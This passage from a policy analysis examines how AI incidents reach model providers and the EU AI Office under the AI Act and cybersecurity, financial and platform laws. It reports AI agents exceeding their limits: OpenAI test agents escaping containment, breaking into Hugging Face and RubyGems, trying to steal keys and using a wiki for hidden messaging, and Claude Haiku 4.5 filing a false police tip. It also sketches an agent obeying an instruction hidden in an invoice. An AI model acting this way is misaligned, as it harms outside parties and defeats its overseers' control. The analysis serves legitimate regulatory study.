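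In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents that had made headlines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Since it asked for the number of incidents, it probably could not work this out from the reports it had received. This does not necessarily mean that either company broke the law, because some of the events may not have met the definition of a serious incident, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

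These requests concerned events that were already public. The AI Office could learn more about downstream harm if it also used Article 91 to ask about events that nobody had reported. It could ask each systemic-risk provider how many notices of possible injuries it had received from customers in the past year, how many it had investigated and how many it had passed on. If a provider with tens of thousands of business customers said it had received none, the AI Office would have good reason to ask how customers can contact the provider.

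Article 91 applies only to the model provider, so the AI Office cannot use it to obtain the call centre's recording or the firm's logs. It needs help from the national authority, which can demand documentation from the firm. Article 75a lets the AI Office order companies to keep data about the AI systems it supervises, but Article 91 contains no equivalent power for models. A provider that deletes data after 30 days may therefore have nothing left to send when a request arrives.

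Staffing limits how many of these questions the AI Office can follow up. About 40 people worked in its AI safety unit in autumn 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, although the amount depends on the budget. Forty people could investigate a few major incidents thoroughly, but they could not trace every national report to a model by hand. Requiring the model's name and version on the incident form would save them much of this work.

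### Whether the AI Office has to tell the model provider

No article of the Act clearly requires the AI Office to pass an incident report to the provider of the model involved. The AI Office must, however, forward direct reports to a national authority, answer requests from national authorities and inform the AI Board before it acts on an alert. The legislators seem to have assumed that the model provider would supply information about its model rather than need it.

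Under the procedural rules in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, a model provider has a right to request access to the Commission's file on it, but only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings in a case that may end in a fine. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the other documents in full, and they may not share them with the provider's engineers. Correspondence with national authorities and the scientific panel is generally excluded. The provider and its advisers may use the documents only for those proceedings and closely related ones, so a technician could not simply use a transcript from the file to correct the model.

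These restrictions make sense for an investigation into a possible violation. If the AI Office suspects that a provider is hiding incidents, it should ask its questions before revealing what it knows. When the Commission tests a model, it can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The restrictions also protect the downstream firm's trade secrets and the injured person's privacy.

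They are much less suitable for an ordinary accident, because each week of silence leaves the fault in every other product built on the model. The confidentiality rules do not seem to prevent the AI Office from sending a short notice with the model version, the type of product, the kind of harm and a summary of the output, but no names. Drug regulators already share reports of side effects with manufacturers. The AI Office could do the same without a change in the law, with an exception where a warning would endanger an investigation.

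For now, a model provider is most likely to learn of an incident from the AI Office when the Office asks it questions. Suppose the Commission receives the notice about the man's death in early May 2029, the national authority adds the name of the model, and on 15 May the AI Office asks the provider whether it has seen similar misjudgements of chest pain. If the question contains enough detail for the provider to suspect that its model contributed to the death, the Code of Practice's ten-day reporting period begins. The provider's report would be due on 25 May, 18 days earlier than if it had waited for the firm's letter. The AI Office would already know about the death, but the report should add the provider's analysis of what the model did.

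## Incidents reported under cybersecurity, financial and platform law

A company may report an AI failure to an authority that has no role under the AI Act. Banks tell their supervisors about outages, hospitals tell cybersecurity teams about attacks, and organisations that leak personal data usually have to tell a data protection authority. Legislators wrote these rules mainly with hackers and failing servers in mind. The forms rarely include questions about AI models, and under the rules the reports do not normally go to the model provider or the AI Office.

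### What each law requires

NIS2 (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) covers cybersecurity in essential services such as energy, transport and health care. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers technology failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products, from routers to phone apps. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and the GDPR requires companies to report breaches of personal data. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, compares all of these laws except the Digital Services Act. It notes that their reporting thresholds and recipients differ, and that their deadlines are less alike than they look.

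| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadlines | Does it ask about an AI model or supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | National cybersecurity team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Not in the directive; national forms differ |
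| DORA | Financial firms | A major technology incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; then 72 hours; then one month | About suppliers, but not AI models |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | A flaw that an attacker has exploited, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | National cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours; then 14 days after a fix is available, or one month for an incident | Optional field for the component |
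| Digital Services Act | Hosting services | Suspicion of a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | No |
| GDPR | Controllers | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Not in the regulation; national forms differ |

ENISA lists 38 fields for the Cyber Resilience Act form, but none is specifically for naming an AI model. The obvious place to name one is the optional "Component name" field, though a manufacturer could also mention the model in the summary or under the root cause.

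The failures in the emergency-call assistant and the wellbeing chatbot probably would not trigger any of these duties. Under NIS2, an incident has to compromise data or the services that a computer system provides. The assistant was running normally when it gave chest pain a low priority, and the chatbot did not leak the woman's conversations.

### Which way the information goes

Where these laws deal with supply chains, they mostly require suppliers to inform customers. Under the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a data breach without undue delay, so a model provider that leaked conversations it handled for the wellbeing firm would have to tell the firm. NIS2 requires organisations to manage security risks from their suppliers and, where appropriate, to warn customers about incidents likely to disrupt the services they receive. Neither law requires a customer to tell its supplier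 that the supplier's product has failed.

DORA regulates the contract between a financial firm and its technology supplier in more detail. Under Article 30, the supplier must help the firm when an incident involves its service, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also warn the firm about developments that could seriously affect it. The firm does not owe the supplier any information. The supplier learns of an incident mainly when its customer asks for help, as with the written agreement under the AI Act.

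Article 28 of DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors can inspect. For critical or important functions, the register includes important subcontractors. A supervisor could use it to find other banks that depend on the same cloud reseller, and perhaps on the same model provider. The register is the closest thing in EU law to a record of who depends on which model, but it covers only finance, is not public, and lists companies and types of service rather than model versions. A model provider that licenses its model to a reseller and takes no part in running it might not count as a subcontractor.

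Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to "the person or entity manufacturing or maintaining the component". This duty could matter a great deal for models bought through a reseller, because the report goes to the component's maker rather than the company that sold it. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker.

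Article 13(6) does not apply until 11 December 2027. The Act's provision on dates, which Prighter reproduces, sets earlier dates only for the reporting duties in Article 14 and a chapter on certification bodies. For 15 months, therefore, a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw to the authorities but need not tell the company that made the faulty component. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from Article 13(6) until somebody substantially modifies them.

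The Commission finalised its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers should report flaws through the component maker's security reporting channel if it has one. They do not have to report a flaw if they can confirm that the maker already knows about it. This exemption makes sense for an ordinary software bug, but if fifty firms found the same flaw in an AI model, 49 of them could choose not to report it. The model provider would then know about the flaw but not how many products it affected.

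### Whether a flaw in a model counts

Article 13(6) can apply to an AI model only if the customer's software is a "product with digital elements". Under the guidance, this term covers apps that people download to their phones but not services that they use only through a web browser, unless the service supports the functions of another product. The wellbeing app would therefore probably qualify, while an emergency-call assistant that dispatchers open in a browser would not.

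The model must also be a component of the product. This is easy to argue for an open-weight model that a firm installs with its software, but much less clear for a model that an app reaches over the internet. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed under its responsibility, and a general-purpose model from another company hardly meets that condition. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the guidance distinguishes such processing from external dependencies and third-party components. A model accessed through an API might be a third-party component, so Article 13(6) could apply.

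Finally, the flaw must be a vulnerability, which the Act defines as a weakness "that can be exploited by a cyber threat" (Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*). On the most natural reading, the definition covers some dangerous faults in models but not others:

| Fault in the model | Is it a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes an AI agent send customer data to a stranger | Very probably, if the weakness is in the model |
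| A user tricks the model into explaining how to make a weapon | Debatable, since the user gets around a safeguard but may not harm the product's security |
| The model gives chest pain a low priority | Probably not |
| The model encourages a patient to stop taking a medicine | Probably not |

The word "exploited" and the Cyber Resilience Act's focus on cybersecurity both suggest that an honest question from a patient is not a cyber threat. A wider reading is arguable, because EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that harm a system's users and does not expressly require an attacker. In its *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Product Compliance Institute notes that the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act.

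A firm might not report even the first fault in the table to the model provider. It could conclude that the vulnerability was in its own product rather than in a component, because the firm had given the agent access to customer data and had not required a person to approve outgoing emails.

Some model providers may have their own duties under the Act. Its definition of a product includes software components that a company sells separately (Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*), so a downloadable model could qualify. If an attacker exploited a vulnerability in the model, the provider would have to notify the national cybersecurity team and ENISA, but that report would not go to the AI Office.

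### Cyber Resilience Act reporting since September 2026

Reporting under Article 14 began on schedule on 11 September 2026. The duty also covers products that were on the market before that date. Three days later, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was working. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer files one report with the cybersecurity team of the country where it has its main establishment. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The team then shares the report with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, but can delay this for security reasons.

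The platform is still incomplete. Companies cannot connect their own systems to it, so an employee has to type in every notification. *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) also found that the platform's countdown does not match the legal deadlines. It makes the second report due 48 hours after the company files the first, instead of 72 hours after the company becomes aware of the problem.

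Voluntary reporting has not started either. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, place it in a later phase, when anyone will be able to report vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses. A developer who stopped an AI agent just before it followed an attacker's hidden instructions could then report this to the authorities, even though nobody had been harmed.

ENISA and the national cybersecurity teams could recognise a pattern across products, but only if manufacturers name the model in their reports. ENISA's first report on trends is due within two years of the start of reporting. The national teams can also inform market surveillance authorities. If the product is a high-risk AI system, the authority that enforces the AI Act also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act, so a cybersecurity report could reach officials who know about AI.

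Such handovers may not work well. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident Response* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Auditors has criticised how the EU responds to major cyber incidents. If cybersecurity bodies have trouble sharing information with each other, they are unlikely to think to inform the AI Office unless specifically told to.

### When another report replaces the AI Act's

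Article 73 of the AI Act, on serious incidents in high-risk systems, contains two exceptions to avoid duplicate reports. Paragraph 9 covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider, it has to report under Article 73 only when fundamental-rights obligations are breached. Paragraph 10 contains the exception for medical devices and for AI that serves as a safety component of one.

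Paragraph 9 does not list the equivalent laws. DORA and NIS2 are plausible candidates, but both deal with the security and availability of computer systems, while the AI Act deals with harm to people, property and the environment. When it announced its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission asked companies for examples of how the different reporting laws interact (*AI Act*, 2025).

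Suppose a bank builds its own system for assessing business loans to sole traders. If the system discriminates against applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank still has to report this under the AI Act. If the system crashes and the bank cannot lend for two days, the bank reports to the financial supervisor under DORA. But if the system runs normally and its wrong scores drive several traders into bankruptcy, the bank may not have to report it. This might not count as a technology incident under DORA, and paragraph 9, read literally, exempts the bank from reporting harm to property because DORA covers the bank. A better reading would count another law as equivalent only if it requires a report about the same kind of harm.

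Paragraph 10 could affect the emergency-call assistant, because software that assesses a patient's symptoms can be a medical device. If the assistant were one, the software firm would report the man's death to the authority for medical devices, not under Article 73. The call centre would still have to inform the AI Act's market surveillance authority, because paragraph 10 limits only Article 73. If the call centre forgot, that authority might not hear of the death and so could not tell the Commission.

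The Commission may add more exceptions. According to a recital of the Digital Omnibus on AI, it can limit particular AI Act duties for regulated products if the law on those products protects people equally well. It is unclear whether the Commission will use this power for incident reporting.

These exceptions do not limit the model provider's own duty under Article 55, but they make the provider less likely to learn of an incident, because the downstream company reports to authorities that have no particular reason to ask about the model.

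### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act does not impose a general duty to report accidents. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. Their operators must assess risks every year, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and send the results to the Commission. An operator might mention in its assessment that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it does not have to describe every person who was harmed.

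As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that the Commission has designated a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT's search function is an obvious candidate. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation.

Designating ChatGPT would not help the woman who used the wellbeing app. The risk assessment would cover OpenAI's own service, but neither it nor the AI Office's supervision of AI in designated services would extend to apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

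### The proposed single entry point

The Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR (procedure 2025/0360) is still a proposal, unlike the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's text of November 2025 would let companies report an incident once, through a single entry point run by ENISA, instead of separately under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and two laws on digital identity and critical infrastructure, according to Matheson's *EU Digital Omnibus Regulations* (2025). Companies would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

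In slides presented to the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that halving reporting costs would save about €41.5 million a year. The estimate covers 160,000 organisations under NIS2, so the average saving would be about €260 a year.

Several member states rejected an entry point managed by ENISA because they feared it would be too complex and could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and there was no sign of one by early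 December.

Neither version would help model providers much. The entry point would not cover the AI Act. The Commission's proposal is meant to let companies "report once, share many", but each report would go only to the recipients named in existing laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The AI Office would therefore receive nothing new. Legislators could change this by adding a question about AI models to the common form and sending the relevant reports to the AI Office.

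### A bank's payments outage

Suppose a bank builds an AI agent to manage its payment systems, using a systemic-risk model bought through a cloud reseller. At 9:00 on Monday 5 February 2029, the agent misreads a warning and switches off a working payment server. Several hundred thousand customers cannot pay by card for six hours. No attacker is involved, and the model and the reseller's service are both running normally.

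The bank notices immediately and classifies the incident as major at 13:00. If the rules of late 2026 still apply, this is who hears about it:

| Recipient | When | What it learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor | By 17:00 on 5 February, with further reports by 8 February and 8 March | Whether the bank blames a supplier; the model's name only if the bank adds it |
| European Central Bank and European Banking Authority | When the supervisor passes on the details | The same |
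| Customers | Without undue delay, if the outage affects their financial interests | Probably nothing |
| Data protection authority | By 9:00 on 8 February, if the loss of access to personal data puts people at risk | Probably nothing |
| Cloud reseller | When the bank asks for help | Whatever the bank tells it |
| Model provider | If the bank or the reseller contacts it | Whatever they tell it |
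| AI Office | No required notice | Nothing |

The bank does not file a separate report under NIS2, because DORA replaces that duty for financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to the agent, since the bank built it for its own use and never put it on the market.

The AI Act probably adds no reporting duty in this case. Annex III does not list the operation of payment systems, so the agent is probably not a high-risk system and the bank has no duty under Article 73. The outage is probably not a serious incident either. Payment systems may count as critical infrastructure, but the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the bank restored the service the same day. The model provider would therefore probably not have to report the outage to the AI Office, even if it knew every detail.

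The provider would still want to know, because the same mistake could shut down a hospital's computers or a power company's control system. It would most likely find out if the bank asked the reseller why the agent misread the warning and the reseller forwarded the question. But the bank may decide that it gave the agent too much freedom, correct its own settings and never ask. The supervisor could use the DORA registers to find other banks with the same supplier and warn them, but DORA does not require it to contact the model provider.

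The provider would have a better chance of hearing about the outage if an attacker had caused it. Suppose the bank had bought the agent from a software firm that launched it in 2028, and had installed it on the bank's own servers. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent obeys it and switches off the server. Once the software firm knows that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the national cybersecurity team and ENISA. If the firm traces the vulnerability to the model, and the model counts as a component, Article 13(6) requires the firm to tell the model provider as well. It could do so directly, without waiting for the bank or the reseller.

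## How known incidents came to light

The emergency call, the wellbeing chatbot and the bank's outage are hypothetical. Six real incidents are documented well enough in public to establish roughly who noticed first and when the model provider found out. Three occurred while OpenAI or Anthropic was training, testing or using its own models, one occurred in OpenAI's own app, and only two involved products that other companies had built.

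### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were meant to stay inside an isolated test environment, but some got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to pass the test. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 700 agents, each a separate run of a model, took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

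Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week. The company informed law enforcement and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not whose model the system used.

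On 17 July OpenAI, a worried Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how it then discovered that the break-in was the work of its own agents. On 19 July a security alert flagged agents misbehaving on OpenAI's internal systems. That activity had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI saw no connection at first. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

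In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had found the break-in, begun to contain it and published a description. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs, beginning almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after a service failed, but the leaders in charge did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

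Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so METR does not confirm what OpenAI learned or when. Hugging Face's post does independently confirm that the victim went public first.

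OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the date does not seem to be public. If the Code of Practice's five-day period for serious cybersecurity breaches began on 20 July, it ended on 25 July.

### RubyGems and the German-language wiki

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download code packages. On 11 May 2026 somebody began flooding it with malicious packages, about 2,000 of them according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). The registry's security team noticed within hours, and on 12 May it announced the attack and said it had paused new registrations.

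Nobody publicly named a suspect for four months. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to internal OpenAI agents, using only the packages themselves, which anyone could download. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same name, lists the main clues. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code looked machine-written. The agents had also been using similar tricks to collect the same sort of public documents as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own.

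The attribution is convincing, but the purpose is less clear. Kitts and colleagues found attempts to steal users' access keys but could not tell whether any had succeeded. According to Euractiv, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that the company was still investigating.

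According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role before they published. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad: either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion had given it good reason to search them, or it knew and kept quiet. The public record does not show which is correct. On 18 September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

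The earlier agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Three of the four people who wrote the public report on that episode also wrote the one on RubyGems. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, believed that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the wiki, but Euractiv reports that it had not. Euractiv is the better source because it got its information on RubyGems directly from the Commission. The disagreement shows that even a specialist who follows the AI Act closely could not work out which incident a confidential report was about.

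### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and similar cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. All of them happened during Anthropic's own tests or internal work, and some involved other US government sites. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

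The police received the tip on the first day but did not recognise it as the work of an AI model, because it was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic took two months in this case, even though no customer or reseller was between it and its model. A company that sees only a customer's prompts is unlikely to be faster.

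### A toy and two deaths

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its annual report on dangerous toys. Its testers had talked at length with Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The bear told them where to find things like knives and matches, and it discussed sex in detail. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access and FoloToy temporarily took the bear off sale. No child is known to have been harmed, so this was at most a near miss. It is also the clearest example of a provider reacting to news about a downstream product, and the news came from a consumer group rather than from the toymaker or a parent.

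The second downstream case is from Belgium. On 28 March 2023 the newspaper La Libre published an interview with a woman whose husband had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot in an app called Chai, which she had found. Xiang (2023), in Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'*, established that the app ran on a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. One of Chai's founders said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had done the tuning that made the chatbot so engaging. There is no public sign that anyone told EleutherAI before the press did. GPT-J is far too small to be a systemic-risk model, and the AI Act did not yet exist, but the case is relevant because it involved an affected family, an app company that had modified an open model, and a developer that could not see how its model was used.

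Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and the public learned of them when the parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI's systems contained strong warning signs while he was alive, but the company could not have learned of his death from the flags. The developer of a model used in another company's app would have had even less information.

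### How long each step took

The intervals in this table run from the start of the attack, the tip or the death.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Until the model provider knew | Until the public knew | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's monitoring, after 2 to 5 days | 9 days | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's role | OpenAI reported it; date not public |
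| RubyGems, May 2026 | RubyGems' security team, within a day | Unknown; at most about 4 months | 1 day for the attack, 123 for OpenAI's apparent role | No formal report by 18 September |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Apparently Anthropic | About 2 months | 10 to 14 weeks | Not known |
| Kumma bear, November 2025 | Consumer testers | Unknown; OpenAI acted within days of the report | Unknown, as the start is unclear | No known injury to report |
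| Chai chatbot, 2023 | The man's widow | Unknown for EleutherAI | Exact date of death not public | Did not exist |
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | His parents | At most 137 days | 137 days | Not known |

Hugging Face and RubyGems took days or hours to notice the damage, because both had security staff watching their systems. Finding out whose model was involved took much longer, and at RubyGems it required three outsiders who had time to read malicious packages. The woman with the wellbeing app has nobody monitoring her health for signs of bad software, and her conversations are private, so no outside researcher could trace them to a model.

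### Whether incidents in internal use are reportable

The first three cases have started a legal argument because the AI Act mainly covers models and systems that companies put on the market. In October 2026, Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that similar incidents in future may not be. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The AI Office also asked about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

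A likely reason for treating the Hugging Face case differently from future ones is that two models were involved. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into a public dataset. Without Sol, OpenAI could have argued that the only model involved was not on the market, and the duty to report would have depended on which of its models were in the test.

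Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Model providers' duties, including incident reporting, presuppose that the model has been placed on the market. On this narrow reading, a dangerous model could stay outside the Act as long as its developer keeps it in the laboratory.

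*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues, by contrast, that a model can fall under the Act without ever being released. Two official texts give this view some support. A recital of the Act exempts a provider's own model only when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that both are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the lifecycle approach in the Commission's guidelines, an internal research model from the same main training run as a model on sale is arguably the same model, so the duty would cover both.

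The narrow reading fits the wording better unless the model is a variant of one already on the market, in which case the wider reading is stronger. Only the developer knows whether a model is such a variant, so the rule is hard for anyone else to apply.

The harm must also be serious enough. Hennis argues that the wiki incident does not qualify, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and harm to a dormant website hardly counts as serious harm to property. The police tip probably doesn't qualify either, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was on the market. The Hugging Face intrusion is a stronger case because the agents took credentials, private code and some internal data, but someone must still argue that this was serious harm to property or a breach of data protection duties. California's SB 53 is broader in one respect. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it covers a model that deceives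 its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. It does not cover cases where an evaluation was designed to provoke the behaviour.

For now, companies "decide how, when, and what to report", as Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*. OpenAI reported its gravest known incident but, according to Euractiv, not the other two. Euractiv takes this as a sign that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. The question of how severe harm must be to count as a serious incident affects all products like the ambulance assistant. The dispute over unreleased models does not affect them, because a software firm can only buy a model that is for sale.

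### What incident databases can and cannot add

Public databases hold many more cases than this table. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable news media. Sidhu and colleagues find that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may be invisible to providers and deployers, so only the people affected can report them. These people's accounts reach a database if a journalist covers them or someone submits them. There seems to be no reliable count of who first noticed the incidents in these databases.

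The databases also count different things. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. When one model appears in many separate products, harm from the same flaw could be recorded as one entry, many entries or none. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such harm as an open problem.

A database that relies on press reports favours incidents with an identifiable victim, a famous company and a transcript to quote. Suppose that chatbots sold under a model provider's own name and products built by other firms each cause 100 serious incidents a year. If journalists find and correctly attribute 10% of the chatbot incidents and 1% of the others, the database will contain ten chatbot incidents and one from a downstream product. Downstream products would then appear ten times safer only because journalists were less likely to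 recognise the model inside them.

The six incidents here have the same bias, because somebody investigated and published all of them. They show that a victim can know about an attack months before anyone publicly names the model's developer, and that a developer can overlook what its own model did, but they don't show how often either happens. As far as the public record shows, the provider did not first hear from its customer in either of the two downstream cases, but two cases are very few. If customers reported 75% of incidents to the model provider, two randomly chosen incidents would both go unreported about one time in 16.

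The intervals are probably also too short, because they can be measured only for incidents that have already come to light. An incident from May 2026 that takes two years to come to light is not yet in the table or any database.

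## Establishing what the model contributed to the harm

The AI agents in the RubyGems attack uploaded the malicious packages themselves, so investigators didn't have to ask whether the agents had caused it. But when a person is hurt while using a downstream product, an investigator has to identify the model, find out what it did, and determine whether the harm would have happened without it.

### Why products with many parts blur the answers

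Even identifying the model can be hard, because a product may contain several. The emergency-call assistant might use one model to turn speech into text and another to rank the call. Some products also have a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheaper model and difficult ones to a stronger model. Two messages in the same conversation can then go to models from different companies. A fine-tuned model may also have a new name, and the firm may have switched models since the incident.

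A model's output depends on everything it received, including any documents that the software retrieved. If the wellbeing app looks up a medicine and its database returns the entry for a different one, the model might accurately summarise the wrong entry. Filters can also block or replace a reply after the model has written it, so the text on the screen is not always the model's.

Whether the model made a difference depends largely on human decisions and medical facts. The dispatcher could have overruled the low priority, and the man might have died even if the ambulance had come at once. The woman may have decided to stop taking her medicine before she asked the chatbot about it. Judging an answer terrible or defensible does not establish whether it contributed to the harm.

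### How strong the link has to be

Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", without explaining how close an indirect link must be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a test for high-risk systems. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. This is the "but for" test familiar to lawyers, as DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. The draft gives four examples of indirect causation:

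- A system misreads a medical image, and the doctor makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks somebody as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
- A recruitment system rejects well-qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that passed.

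In all four, somebody acts on the system's output. By the same reasoning, the dispatcher's decision would not break the causal link between the assistant and the man's death.

To establish a link under the draft, it is enough that it is "reasonably likely" or "more probable" that the harm would not have occurred without the software. These are different standards. A one-in-three chance that the software made the difference might meet the first standard, but it would not meet the second.

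Another exception covers unexpected use and unexpected errors by users. The wellbeing firm might argue that its app was for stress and poor sleep, not for advice about medicines. This argument is weak because the draft includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people who sleep badly can be expected to ask about their pills.

The draft guidance does not cover the reporting duty of systemic-risk model providers, although Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) suggests that companies subject to both this duty and the one the guidance covers could use it as a reference. An investigator who applies the "but for" test to a model also has to decide what would have taken the model's place, such as a corrected version, a competitor's model or no AI at all. The draft does not specify which of these to use.

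The guidance does not seem to have been finalized. In May 2026, the European Commission's web page still had only the draft, although Latham & Watkins had expected the final text to apply from August.

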